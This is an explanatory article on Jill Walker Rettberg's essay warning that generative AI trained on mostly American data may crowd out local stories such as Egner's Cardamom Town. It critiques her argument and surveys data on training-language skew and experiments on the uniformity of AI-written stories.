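# Jill Walker Rettberg's essay "How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives"

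## What does the essay say?

*How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives* is an essay of about 600 words by Jill Walker Rettberg, a professor of digital culture at the University of Bergen in Norway. It appeared in *Issues in Science and Technology*, an American policy magazine, in Winter 2024 (pp. 77–79). Rettberg warns that generative AI trained mostly on American material may crowd out the stories that other countries tell. She concludes that the people who build it need the humanities.

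According to the University of Bergen's *Jill Walker Rettberg*, Rettberg co-directs the university's Center for Digital Narrative, which studies storytelling that people and computer systems produce together and has €15 million from the Norwegian Research Council for 2023 to 2033. Her book *Machine Vision* (2023) is about facial recognition, surveillance cameras, TikTok filters and other technologies that change how people see the world, with many examples from art, games and science fiction. She has since turned from images to language, and argues in a profile at the University of Siegen that generative AI's cultural biases are harder to spot than those of facial recognition.

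The magazine, *Issues in Science and Technology*, is a quarterly from the National Academy of Sciences and Arizona State University. Its editor wrote an anniversary note as it entered its fortieth year (Margonelli, 2023). On the *About Us* page, the editors distinguish it from popular magazines, where journalists report on experts, and from professional journals, where experts write for colleagues. They want researchers, government officials and business leaders to present ideas to a broad audience. This aim explains much of the essay's style, which is personal and quick, without footnotes.

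Rettberg's piece opened Issues in Science and Technology's *An AI Society*, a collection of eleven short essays by social scientists and humanities scholars. The essays came out of a working group on AI and justice that the AI scholar Kate Crawford convened at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. Each contributor takes one problem and looks for research or policy that might help with it. Crawford and the law professor Jason Schultz write about copyright, for instance, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman about military targeting.

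### Generative AI and its training data

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other media from patterns learned from existing examples, called its training data. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is generative AI that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or word fragment.

Suppose the training data include a thousand stories about a thief, and in nine hundred of them the thief goes to prison. During training, the software predicts the next word of a text, compares its prediction with the real word, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the real word slightly more probable. The nine hundred prison stories shift those numbers in one direction, and the other hundred partly reverse the shift. When somebody later asks for a story about a thief, the model calculates a probability for each possible next word, picks one (usually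 one of the likelier ones), adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can still produce a story in which the thief is pardoned, but it won't do so often unless the request steers it towards that ending.

Researchers can measure this lean towards the common. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) points out that a frequent word is by definition more likely to occur again, as is a word that often follows a particular run of words. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) varied how rare the words in grammatical sentences were, and every base model it tested gave lower probability to the sentences with rarer words. (A base model has not yet had alignment training, the further training that steers a model towards answers its developer considers acceptable.) *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models' preference for typical and related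 words made them worse at rating a possible event above an impossible one. These findings are about words and sentences, while Rettberg is concerned with plots.

Image generators learn from pictures with captions. In the essay printed after Rettberg's, Crawford and Schultz write that LAION-5B, the dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, holds five billion images and captions from the internet.

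### From a clothes dryer to a warning

Rettberg begins with her attempt to install a new dryer at home in Bergen. She searched the Norwegian version of Google in Norwegian, but most of the results assumed a gas dryer, which Norwegians do not use. When she narrowed the search to electric dryers, the instructions described set-ups that do not exist in Norway either. She concluded that she was reading machine translations of pages from elsewhere, which were useless in a Norwegian house. She solved the problem by going to the local hardware store.

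From this, Rettberg draws a general warning that the spread of generative AI brings an underrated risk, "the loss of diverse cultural narratives, content, and heritage". If developers and policymakers neglect the cultural side of the technology, she thinks human expression is "likely" to settle into the patterns of the largely American content from which these systems learn. She is making a forecast and does not claim that the loss has already happened. Later she writes that generative AI "might well" bury certain stories, and that the current wave "threatens" the world's narratives if it goes "unchecked".

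Rettberg observes that generative AI is also moving into word processors and search engines, so it is time to ask which stories it can generate and which it will not.

### The pictures Midjourney would not make

Rettberg's evidence that AI is biased is an experiment in which researchers asked the image generator Midjourney for pictures of Black physicians treating poor white children. Midjourney kept showing the children as Black. After several rounds, the closest match showed a shirtless medicine man in feathers and beads looking at a blond child in similar dress.

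Rettberg does not name the researchers behind the experiment, which Alenichev, Kingori and Grietens (2023) described in *Reflections before the storm*, a commentary for *The Lancet Global Health*. They wanted to reverse two stock images of global health, the white saviour and the suffering Black child. The counts come from Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. In more than 350 images, the children were almost always Black, and in about 22 the doctors were white, although the team had asked for Black African doctors. The team also asked for traditional African healers helping white children. Of 152 results, 25 showed white men in beads and bold prints, and only one showed a Black healer with a white child, which is the picture Rettberg describes. Midjourney could produce Black African doctors alone and suffering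 white children alone, but it almost never combined the two.

Alenichev told NPR that this was not a rigorous study. NPR's explanation is the training data, since image generators in effect remix existing pictures, and photographers have for decades taken pictures of white aid workers with suffering people of colour. Nobody outside Midjourney can check this. The company did not reply to NPR's questions, and Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) call the datasets of such platforms "notoriously opaque" in *The elephant in the room*. Another case in the NPR report fits the explanation. The Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua asked Midjourney for elegant Africans on a fashion runway and got people in tatters. After he supplied about 40 pictures of his own, including some of his parents, he got the elegant images he wanted.

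### Cardamom Town

The essay's main example is *Folk og røvere i Kardemomme by* (*When the Robbers Came to Cardamom Town*), a 1955 children's book written and illustrated by Thorbjørn Egner. Rettberg summarizes the plot in two sentences. The criminologist Thomas Ugelvik retells it at length in *Three burglars, a friendly police inspector, and a vegetarian fox* (2022).

Cardamom is a small, faraway town whose one law is to leave others in peace, be fair and kind, and otherwise do as you like. Its policeman, Bastian, is a friendly man who also organises the town fête. Three robbers, Casper, Jesper and Jonathan, live outside the town with a lion that once ate Jesper's big toe. When their food runs out, they creep in at night and steal from the baker and the butcher. The butcher wants them arrested. Bastian asks him whether he has ever arrested people who keep a lion, and the butcher apologises.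 The robbers also kidnap the formidable Aunt Sophie to keep house for them, but she makes them wash and tidy, and they are soon glad to send her back.

The butcher, the baker and the grocer finally catch the three robbers in the bakery and march them to the police station on a rope. Bastian sentences them to 48 days. They ask whether the cell is warm and whether there will be food, and when they hear that they will get three meals a day, they decide it's not so bad. Mrs Bastian brings breakfast and flowers. The barber comes to cut their hair and learns that they were once street musicians, so Bastian puts on a concert in the square. Then fire breaks out in the tower of old Tobias, who forecasts the weather, trapping his puppy and parrot. Bastian reasons that robbers must be good at climbing and unlocks the cell. They rescue the animals, help put out the fire and are pardoned on the spot.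 Casper immediately becomes the town's fire officer, and the three stroll round the square, greeting everyone, to find out what it is like to be ordinary people. Soon Jesper is a circus ringmaster and Jonathan an apprentice baker.

In Rettberg's summary, the thieves are comical figures who steal food because they are hungry and do not understand that people have to work. Egner himself moved the story in that direction. Bjørkøy (2011), in *To utgaver, én tekst*, compared the first edition of 1955 with Egner's 1980 revision and found that the robbers' song had changed. The robbers were originally also after a little silver and gold, but in the revision they take meat, pork and potato crisps, which makes the robbing look more innocent and more necessary.

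Norwegians know all this very well. Egner's major works started on the radio, and Ugelvik, citing a biography of Egner, reports that 94 per cent of Norwegian children and 47 per cent of adults listened to the national broadcaster's Saturday children's programme in 1953. Parents and children know the songs by heart. Families can walk around a full-scale Cardamom Town at a zoo and amusement park outside Kristiansand, and a Norwegian-Danish animated film, listed by the Danish Film Institute, reached Danish cinemas in February 2023. The play was also popular abroad, selling 50,000 tickets in Reykjavik when the city had 70,000 people. Kristin Ørjasæter of the Norwegian Institute for Children's Books attributes part of Egner's influence to the times. She told Science Norway, in *Popular children's books from the 1950s contribute to Norway's special view*, that Norway then had a single broadcasting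 channel, whereas children now choose among books, computer games and much else.

### Rehabilitation, Disney and templates to live by

Rettberg chose the book because of how it treats criminals. She claims that the story "supports the Norwegian criminal justice system's priority of rehabilitation over punishment". She does not explain how it does this, and she does not say that Egner's story led to Norway's prison policy or that the policy would fail without it.

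Ugelvik develops the same idea more fully. He reads the book as a story of desistance, the criminologists' word for the process by which people stop offending. He argues that Norwegian parents still read it aloud partly because they want their children to learn that people who behave badly can change if others treat them well, and that each bedtime reading passes this value on. His evidence is a close reading of two children's books, and he says that showing an effect on actual offenders would take substantial research. The Swedish theatre director Sofia Jupither argued in 2013 that the book harms children by teaching them to conform and keep to their place, and many Norwegian intellectuals defended Egner. When an interviewer compared the criminologist Nils Christie's ideas on punishment with Bastian's, Christie replied that he was proud of the likeness.

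Rettberg contrasts Cardamom Town with two kinds of American story. Disney films have clear villains who are punished at the end, while Hollywood's heist and gangster films glorify the criminal. Few stories of either kind feature a thief who gets a haircut and a job. She fears that chatbots and search engines all over the world will fill their answers with so many "homogenized American narratives" that people will stop coming across stories like Egner's, even though those stories will still exist.

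This would matter, in her view, because "narrative archetypes give us templates to live by". A narrative archetype is her term for a story pattern that recurs across differently worded stories, such as the villain who is punished at the end. The stories people hear and tell shape what they can imagine doing and how they understand what others do. People learn that criminals can be rehabilitated, or that criminals deserve a bad end, depending on which pattern they grow up with.

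### The call for the humanities

In the last paragraph, Rettberg writes that scholars in the humanities and social sciences have long studied and criticised AI, but that almost all of its development has happened in computer science, data science, statistics and mathematics. Current systems work with language, narrative and culture, which the humanities study, so she makes one recommendation: "We have reached a point where AI development needs the humanities." She does not say who should hire humanities scholars or what they would do at an AI company. Her detailed proposals are in a separate policy brief on AI and European culture. Returning to the dryer at the end of the essay, she says she wants the humanities involved not only so that she can install her appliances, but so that communities keep the stories that shape them.

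Rettberg calls the training content "largely American" but gives no figure or source for any model. She also reports no test of a language model. Her two pieces of evidence about software are a web search and an image generator, and she does not ask a chatbot for a story about three thieves to see what happens to them. She did not publish an experiment with AI-written stories until 2025. The essay does not discuss small languages separately. Rettberg did search in Norwegian, but she complained that the results assumed a foreign house, and she does not ask whether a model would write worse, or tell different stories, in a language with few speakers.

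## Does the argument hold together?

Rettberg moves quickly from a clothes dryer to the loss of cultural heritage, and she leaves the reader to work out the steps in between. In order, they are roughly these:

1. Generative AI learns mostly from American, or at least English-language, content.
2. It favours the patterns that are common in that content over rare ones.
3. Its output gets into search engines and writing tools, where it displaces local stories.
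4. Stories shape what people think possible.
5. So cultures lose stories, and with them the values that the stories carry.

Rettberg gives evidence for only one of these steps, the preference for common patterns, and that evidence is about pictures. She asserts the American make-up of the training data in passing, although this is the easiest step to document. She is right that companies are putting generative AI into word processors and search engines, but her claim that local stories will then give way is a prediction. She spends three sentences on the idea that stories shape what people think possible, and cites no source for it. These gaps are not unusual in a short magazine essay, but they mean that the support has to come from elsewhere.

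### How American is the training data?

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, reports that 93 per cent of the model's training data, by word count, was in English. About 60 per cent of the training mix came from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and the rest came from other web pages, books and the English Wikipedia. OpenAI kept the Common Crawl pages that resembled text it considered good, and it gave extra weight to the sources it rated highest. As a result, it trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia more than three times over, but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

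The other figure concerns geography. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a dataset of 365 million English documents from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. They looked up the server locations of 175,000 randomly chosen pages and found 51.3 per cent in the United States. India had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03 per cent, though each has tens of millions of English speakers. Dodge and colleagues point out that a server's location is a rough guide to the writer's, since many websites rent space in distant data centres. C4 also excludes nearly everything that is not in English, so the 51.3 per cent is a share of the English-language web, not of the whole web.

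Both figures are history by now, but the imbalance persists. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the languages in the training data of several models that anyone can download. They compared these with a sample of Common Crawl:

| | English | Chinese | All languages outside Common Crawl's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | 4.1% | 15.3% |
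| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9% | 3.1% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 1.0% |

The last column groups Norwegian with every other language outside the top ten. Together, these languages make up an estimated 1.7 per cent of Llama 3.1's data, but 15.3 per cent of the web sample.

Developers rarely publish these breakdowns, so Takase and Honda had to infer them. They gave each model only the marker that opens a text, let it generate 100,000 passages and counted the languages in them. For Llama 2, an older model whose breakdown Meta did publish, their ranking of languages agreed well with the real one (a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). The method doesn't work on closed commercial chatbots, and the estimates come from small versions of each model.

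Ready-made datasets are also skewed towards English. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, 57.4 per cent of the data by volume is in English alone, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Only 18.5 per cent of the world's people speak English.

English text isn't necessarily American, and Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) tried to separate the two in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted both in six large training collections. American spellings made up 73 per cent in Wikipedia, the most balanced of the six, and 87 per cent in a collection of books, which probably matters most for storytelling. American forms also dominated all 21 public datasets they checked for later training, including alignment training. Nayeem and Rafiei attribute the imbalance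 partly to the worldwide reach of American media, technology companies and online platforms.

So "largely American" is a fair description of the language, but it's much less clear that it fits the stories, because none of these researchers counted plots. A Norwegian who writes in English may well use American spelling. The largest single source in C4 is Google's patent website, which contains little about what should happen to thieves. The American content is also only a selection of American writing. Dodge and colleagues found that a filter for obscene words had disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people.

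### From common words to common plots

Language models do lean towards common words and typical events. But a plot is much bigger than a word, and can be common in one respect and rare in another. Cardamom Town treats its robbers in an unusual way, though its fire, rescue and happy ending are quite ordinary.

Rettberg's own contrast is also awkward, because the two American patterns she names, Disney's punished villains and Hollywood's glamorous gangsters, teach opposite lessons about crime. It isn't obvious what a "homogenized" mixture of the two would look like. Her worry makes more sense as a worry about defaults. Somebody who asks a chatbot only for a story about three thieves will probably get one of the usual endings, but they could probably get a story in which a kind policeman reforms the thieves by asking for it. The danger is that most people won't think to ask, especially if they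 have never come across such a story.

The essay's closest thing to evidence for this is the image experiment, in which Midjourney drew the wrong children. But the researchers were studying representational bias, the stereotyped association of people or groups with traits or roles, and their experiment didn't show the loss of any plot. Oxford's Ethox Centre summarises their conclusion as that racism, sexism and coloniality are embedded in society and surface in everyday settings, including AI.

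Other tests have found the same kind of bias in image generators, though the stereotype varies with the scene. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* tested four generators, including Midjourney, and found too many white patients for every disease it examined. Midjourney had kept producing Black children, by contrast, when the prompt was about poverty and doctors. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* also tested four generators and found that pictures of anaesthetists and intensive care staff showed mostly light-skinned men, especially in senior posts.

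Still, Rettberg could use the experiment as an analogy. Midjourney could draw each half of the picture that the researchers wanted, but almost never both together. Cardamom Town is also an unusual combination of familiar parts. A language model can surely write about robbers, policemen and prison cells, but it may rarely write about a cell with flowers on the breakfast tray. The analogy is a reason to test language models, but it can't replace the tests.

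### What the dryer and the robbers can prove

The dryer story does not involve a chatbot. Rettberg blamed machine translation, but both machine translation and bad search results predate the current wave of generative AI. She also establishes only that the pages came from elsewhere, not that they were American.

The story is still a better example than it looks. The pages were in Norwegian and "appeared Norwegian", as she puts it, but only someone familiar with Norwegian laundry rooms would notice that the contents were foreign. A generated story could have the same problem, with a hero called Ola and a fjord in the background but a plot from somewhere else. Neither statistics on the languages in training data nor a check on whether a chatbot writes good Norwegian would reveal this.

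Cardamom Town shows what Norwegians could lose, but it is poor evidence that they are losing it, because a story with its own amusement park is about as safe as a Norwegian story can be. The stories at risk would be less famous ones and those not yet written, which are hard to use as examples because readers of an American policy magazine would not know them.

### Three losses that need separating

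Rettberg writes about losing stories, burying them and impoverishing them as if they were the same harm, but these are at least three different harms.

Local stories may become harder to find, which is what "bury" suggests. This is a problem of search and recommendation. A parent who types in Egner's title will presumably still find the book, but one who asks for a good bedtime story about robbers may not. A child who asks a chatbot to make up such a story won't be looking for an existing book.

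Models may be unable to produce such stories, or may do so only on request. Rettberg raises this possibility when she asks what kinds of stories generative AI will not generate. This harm is the easiest to test, since anyone can ask a model for a few hundred stories and read the endings. But it would not by itself take anything away from Norwegians, because parents who can't invent a good story can still read one aloud, as many already do.

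The gravest possibility is that people stop telling the stories. Evidence of that would have to come from families, schools, theatres and publishers, not from an experiment on software. The harm to values depends almost entirely on whether it happens. A chatbot's version matters little as long as Norwegian children still hear about Bastian and the robbers at bedtime, and if they no longer do, being able to get the plot from a chatbot would make up for little of the loss.

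Each harm can occur without the others, and they call for different remedies: better local search, better training data, or support for the people and institutions that pass stories on. Even the last harm leads to a loss of values only if stories have the influence Rettberg attributes to them. She gives no evidence that they do, and Ugelvik has not shown an effect on offenders either. Her claim about influence is modest, since she does not think stories determine how people behave, so it supports only a modest claim about what is lost.

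### American culture before AI

The most serious difficulty for the argument is that American stories spread around the world long before chatbots existed. The Disney films and gangster films that Rettberg contrasts with Cardamom Town have been available to Norwegians for generations, and people have worried about their influence for generations too. Alenichev and colleagues blame films such as *The Lion King* and *Tarzan* for some of the clichés about Africa that AI now reproduces, and they cite Dorfman and Mattelart's *How to Read Donald Duck*, a 1975 attack on the "imperialist ideology" of Disney comics. Norwegians kept singing Egner's songs throughout this time, so the argument needs a reason to expect AI to displace local stories when Hollywood did not.

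Cardamom Town survived partly because it had a head start. Egner's works reached a nation with a single broadcasting channel, and parents who grew up with them passed them on. Their survival shows that an established classic can withstand American competition. It is little evidence of whether a new story of the same kind could become a classic today, and no evidence about the local stories that did not survive Hollywood, which nobody cites because they have been forgotten.

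The better reply is that AI now takes part in the writing. A Disney film competes with Norwegian stories for a child's time, but it doesn't suggest the next paragraph to a Norwegian author. A teacher who asks a chatbot for an end-of-term play gets a text in Norwegian, written for that class and occasion, and it counts as a local story. Imported films never counted as local, which is one reason people could enjoy them and still keep their own stories separate. If the AI suggests foreign plots, they become part of the Norwegian story while it is being written, before there is a separate story to protect.

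This makes generative AI a different kind of influence from film and television, but not necessarily a stronger one. Writers can reject its suggestions, and a Norwegian who wants to write about forgiving robbers may find a chatbot helpful. Researchers have since run experiments on how much the suggestions change what people write.

### A reply from Columbia

Dennis Yi Tenen, an associate professor of English and comparative literature at Columbia University, responded to Rettberg's essay in the *Forum*, the letters section of *Issues in Science and Technology* (Spring 2024). In the response, which is also online as *Drowning in a Mechanical Chorus*, he says he likes the essay but thinks the problem goes deeper than software.

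Tenen thinks English results crowded out Norwegian ones in the dryer episode. He attributes this to the economic dominance of American technology companies and to the millions of people, "from Moldova to Mumbai", who learn English for their careers. This doesn't quite fit Rettberg's case, because her useless results were in Norwegian. Tenen expects search engines to get better at local answers, and he thinks a model trained on Norwegian folk tales and children's books would serve Norwegians better. He credits Rettberg with encouraging "tightly curated" datasets of this kind, but the printed essay never mentions them.

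Takase and Honda's results from Japan provide some support for his point about local data. A version of Llama 3.1 scored 65.5 on a test of knowledge about Japan after further training on 210 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of Japanese, up from 27.5. A small model trained on plenty of Japanese from the start reached 68.2, well ahead of a model ten times its size trained on little Japanese. But each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power spent on Japanese by the same factor. Norwegian has far fewer speakers and far less text, so developers would run out of material much sooner. The test also consisted of quiz questions, and a model may correctly name who wrote a folk tale without ever writing anything like one.

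Tenen's "crucial point" is that no technical fix can produce a model fairer than the world behind its data. People would have to improve themselves first. Alenichev and colleagues also see repairing datasets as a short-term comfort that leaves the real images and the history behind them unchanged.

This may be right as a statement about politics, but it seems too strong as a limit on engineering, and it fits badly with his own remarks about Norwegian data. An estimated 92 per cent of Llama 3.1's training data is English, compared with 43 per cent of the web sample, so its developers could do a good deal to reduce the imbalance before the unfairness of the world limited them. Developers can also give a language a larger share of the training data than it has on the web. An estimated 36 per cent of the data for the Japanese model LLM-jp-3 is Japanese, about nine times the language's share of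 the same web sample.

*Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (Klein, Martin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a premise close to Tenen's, that generative AI "can never be representative", and draws a more practical conclusion. It advises developers to stop seeking a representative dataset and to acknowledge that every dataset encodes somebody's perspective. On that view, a Norwegian model trained on a lot of Egner would be no less legitimate than an American one trained on a lot of patents.

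Tenen adds a worry that Rettberg does not raise, that machine-written text may soon outnumber human text and future models will learn mainly from the output of earlier ones. He calls the result overfitting, in which a model "follows too closely in its own footsteps" and cannot cope with anything new. (Researchers more often call this deterioration model collapse.) Tenen gives no figures, but machine-written text was in training data early on. More than a tenth of the patents that Dodge and colleagues found in C4 came from offices that require filing in a language other than English, and Google machine-translates patents that exist only in other languages. The feedback Tenen describes would strengthen the effect that concerns Rettberg, because a model's usual plots would enter the web, the next model would learn from them, and those plots would become even more common.

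Tenen nevertheless has "no doubt" that human creativity will survive, and points out that chess became livelier after computers learned to play it. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests. Unlike storytelling, chess has the same rules everywhere, and tournaments can ban computer help, a rule publishers would find hard to enforce. Creativity in general could also flourish while the stories of small countries fade. Tenen fears that the voices of future George R. R. Martins and Toni Morrisons might drown, but he models both examples on American writers.

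## What have experiments with AI-written stories found?

Rettberg's essay did not test its argument. In January 2025, she and Hermann Wigers, a colleague at the Center for Digital Narrative, did so by having a language model write stories for almost every country and examining what happened in them. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) reports that the names and landscapes vary from country to country, but the plot mostly stays the same. Rettberg and Wigers call this convergence on the same few plots narrative homogenisation.

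### One plot for 236 countries

The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential {demonym} story", with {demonym} replaced by a nationality such as "Norwegian" or "Angolan". A script sent it to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that was then one of those behind ChatGPT, 50 times for each of 236 countries. That produced 11,800 stories, and another 50 came from a prompt with no nationality. The prompt included the word "potential" because the model had often summarised existing novels without it. Adding the word also had the accidental effect that most stories, including all the Norwegian ones, were in English instead of the country's language, which the model had usually used before. This suited the researchers because English is easier to analyse.

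The stories come to almost 20 million words, so nobody read them all. Software counted the words, and "heart" came first, followed by "story", "feel", "spirit" and "village". Rettberg closely read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories and sampled those from many other countries. She found that after about ten stories from any one country, the rest repeated the same material.

In the typical American story, a woman comes back to her small home town after stressful years in the city. An old friend or neighbour tells her that people are leaving, that there is a drought, or that a developer wants to knock down the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay. Twenty-three of the 50 American titles begin with "The Last Train", and 14 of those are "The Last Train Home". In one story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their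 phones until the protagonist puts on a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. Some of the Indian protagonists want to leave their village to get an education, but many return.

Rettberg and Wigers did not count how many of the 11,800 stories follow this plot. Their evidence is strongest for the 200 stories from four countries that Rettberg read closely. For the rest of the world, they relied on samples and on colleagues who read stories from countries they knew.

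The stories follow the same plot even where it fits badly. The Palestinian stories are full of olive trees and people who stand firm together, but the words "attack", "gun" and "kill" never appear. In one story, soldiers force a village into a refugee camp. The heroine organises meetings, the villagers paint murals, supporters abroad hold protests, and a peace agreement eventually lets everyone go home. But another story shows Israeli soldiers with raised batons advancing on a group of boys, and it ends with the conflict unresolved. The war is more distant in the Israeli stories. Their protagonists often have one Jewish and one Arab parent, or make friends with an Arab neighbour, and their opponents are masked vandals or a developer who wants to build hotels on an olive grove.

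### Freya and the Ash Lad

The Norwegian heroine is usually called Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin. She lives in a village by a fjord or a mountain, or has just come home from the city. Inspired by her grandmother's tales or an old map, she walks into the forest and meets a guardian spirit, who warns her that people and nature are out of balance. She restores the balance by organising the villagers or by coming to terms with herself. Twenty of the 50 stories have the same title, "The Whispering Pines". Rettberg and Wigers point out that Freya is a very rare name in Norway today and that deep pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords. Like the clothes dryer, these details seem Norwegian but would look wrong to a Norwegian reader.

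They think the plot is foreign too, and compare it with Norway's best-known folktales, about Askeladden, the Ash Lad. He leaves an oppressive family to seek his fortune, cheerfully beats his opponents with simple tricks, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never looks back. Freya's story differs at almost every stage. She typically returns to her home village, corrects an imbalance there through meetings or soul-searching, and ends up in a happier version of the same place.

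This is a good contrast, but the Ash Lad is only one Norwegian hero. In Cardamom Town nobody leaves for good either, and Bastian puts on a concert in the square. To show that the generated plot is un-Norwegian, the study would need a broad sample of the stories Norwegians tell, which it doesn't have.

### The essay's forecast and the result

Rettberg and Wigers do not discuss Cardamom Town, but their results can be compared with the essay's forecast. Rettberg had feared that AI would give everyone the same few stories, and gpt-4o-mini came close to giving everyone the same one. Conflicts in its stories end in reconciliation, often with a festival, and the tone is closer to Cardamom Town than to a gangster film. The punished villains and glamorous criminals that the essay had led readers to expect do not dominate.

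The pattern may still be American. Rettberg and Wigers think it closely resembles the plots of Hallmark Channel films, apart from the missing romance. They cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark films, in which 40 per cent of the protagonists returned to the small town where they grew up. If the plot does come from these films, Rettberg was right that its source was American, but wrong about the genre.

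The generated stories are also less like Egner's than they first appear. His robbers steal, and the town has to decide what to do with them. In the generated stories, a drought or an imbalance with nature needs no forgiveness, and the developers and vandals are too vague to reform. These stories have the friendly mood of Cardamom Town but lack the idea that Rettberg valued in it, that people who have done wrong can become good neighbours. Nobody asked gpt-4o-mini for a story about thieves, though, so we don't know whether it would have reformed them.

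### What one prompt can't settle

Rettberg and Wigers used a model that was small at the time and is now old. They also wonder whether their prompt caused the similarity. It may well have contributed, because asking for "a Norwegian story" encourages a model to include fjords and heritage. A Norwegian parent is more likely to ask for a story about a dragon, and would ask in Norwegian. The study doesn't show whether asking in Norwegian would have changed the plot.

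There is also no matched set of human stories for comparison. Fifty people who were given the same prompt and had no particular interest in the task might write a good deal about grandmothers and villages too.

The cause is also unclear. The plot may come from the training data, or alignment training may have steered the model away from violence and towards community events. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that the blandness of the Palestinian and Israeli stories comes from both. Nina Beguš, who has compared human and AI stories, found that just 7 per cent of the human stories included same-sex relationships, a smaller share than in stories from recent AI tools. She told Jason Pohl of UC Berkeley that developers' choices during alignment can override the values in the training data. If that also holds for plots, more Norwegian training data might not be enough to bring the Ash Lad into AI-written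 stories.

### Newer models against human authors

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger experiment that includes human stories. It took 10,272 published short stories and used a model to work out a writing prompt that could have led to each one. Five newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, then wrote 51,336 stories from those prompts. With the human originals, this made 61,608 stories, averaging about 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash also answered 304 questions about every story, such as whether the narrator explains the theme or how often the plot jumps in time. Human checks of a small sample agreed well with its answers.

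| Share of stories in which... | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| the narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| there are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| the protagonist's choices bring about the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| the resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| the protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |

The Norwegian heroine who comes to terms with herself would fit this pattern. Russell and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell human from AI stories using only narrative features, with questions about style removed. It scored 93.2 out of 100 on a measure that gives both groups equal weight. When they had Gemini rewrite clichés and purple prose in 278 of its own stories, the score for those stories fell only from 95.5 to 93.9. This supports Rettberg's view that the uniformity lies deeper than the wording, where an author who tidies up a chatbot's prose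 may not notice it.

The five models also resembled one another. On this set of features, the average distance between human and AI stories was about one and a half times the distance between two models. Among the six stories written from the same prompt, the human one was the most unusual 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance. Some of this is to be expected, because the human stories come from many writers, all good enough to be published, while each model is in effect one writer. But these reasons do not explain as easily why models from five different companies are alike, and the likeness means that switching chatbots only partly helps to avoid the usual plots.

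Russell and colleagues found that AI stories are alike, but they did not compare countries, so their result does not show that the stories are American. The AI stories also named specific books and authors about half as often as human stories did and generally avoided real brands and places, and it is hard for a story to be very local without such references.

### Does it help to name the country?

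An older experiment suggests that it does, at least for opinions. In *Auditing and Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) put ten questions from international values surveys to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, such as whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. They told each model to answer as an average human being and placed its answers on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Then they measured how far each model's answers were from those of real people in 107 countries and territories.

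GPT-4's answers were closest to those of Andorra and Finland (a distance of 0.36 for both) and furthest from Jordan's (4.24). The models' answers generally resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Norway is in the second group, so GPT-4's default opinions were probably less of a threat to Norwegians than to Jordanians.

Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. GPT-4's average distance fell from 2.53 to 1.52, and the distance for Jordan also fell to 1.52. The instruction improved results for 78.5 per cent of countries but worsened them for South Korea and Taiwan.

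Rettberg and Wigers also named the country in nearly all their prompts, and got stories with local scenery but the same plot. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. A model's answers to ten survey questions can move closer to a country's average without the model telling stories the way people there do.

### A Norwegian folktale becomes a German one

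*"The Sweetheart in the Forest" and the Synthetic Storytellers* (Refsum, 2025) compares AI-written tales with a real Norwegian tradition. In September 2025, Anne Sigrid Refsum, who works with Rettberg in Bergen, collected 32 tales by asking ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude in Norwegian for the folktale "Kjæresten i skogen" ("The Sweetheart in the Forest"). She identified it either by its title or by its number in the international classification of folktales.

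In the original, a young woman visits her rich suitor a day early and finds his beautiful house empty except for a caged bird, which warns her to be bold, but not too bold. Deeper in the house, she finds buckets of blood and dead women. She hides under the bed while the suitor murders another woman, and picks up the victim's severed finger with a ring on it. At the engagement party, she tells the story as if it were a dream, then shows the guests the finger. They kill the suitor and burn him and his house.

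When Refsum asked for the tale by title, most of the results were inventions with little connection to the original, but when she asked by number, they closely resembled the Brothers Grimm's version, "The Robber Bridegroom". In every Norwegian variant the suitor's house is splendid, which makes the warning more disturbing. In all but two of the generated tales it is dark and dirty, as in Grimm. The Norwegian story hints at sexual violence, but most of the AI versions that follow this tale type have the Grimms' cannibals. Some details from the German plot appear where they make no sense, such as a forest that smells of rotten meat in a tale without cannibalism. Half of the tales end happily ever after, sometimes by having the heroine marry "a nice and honest man".

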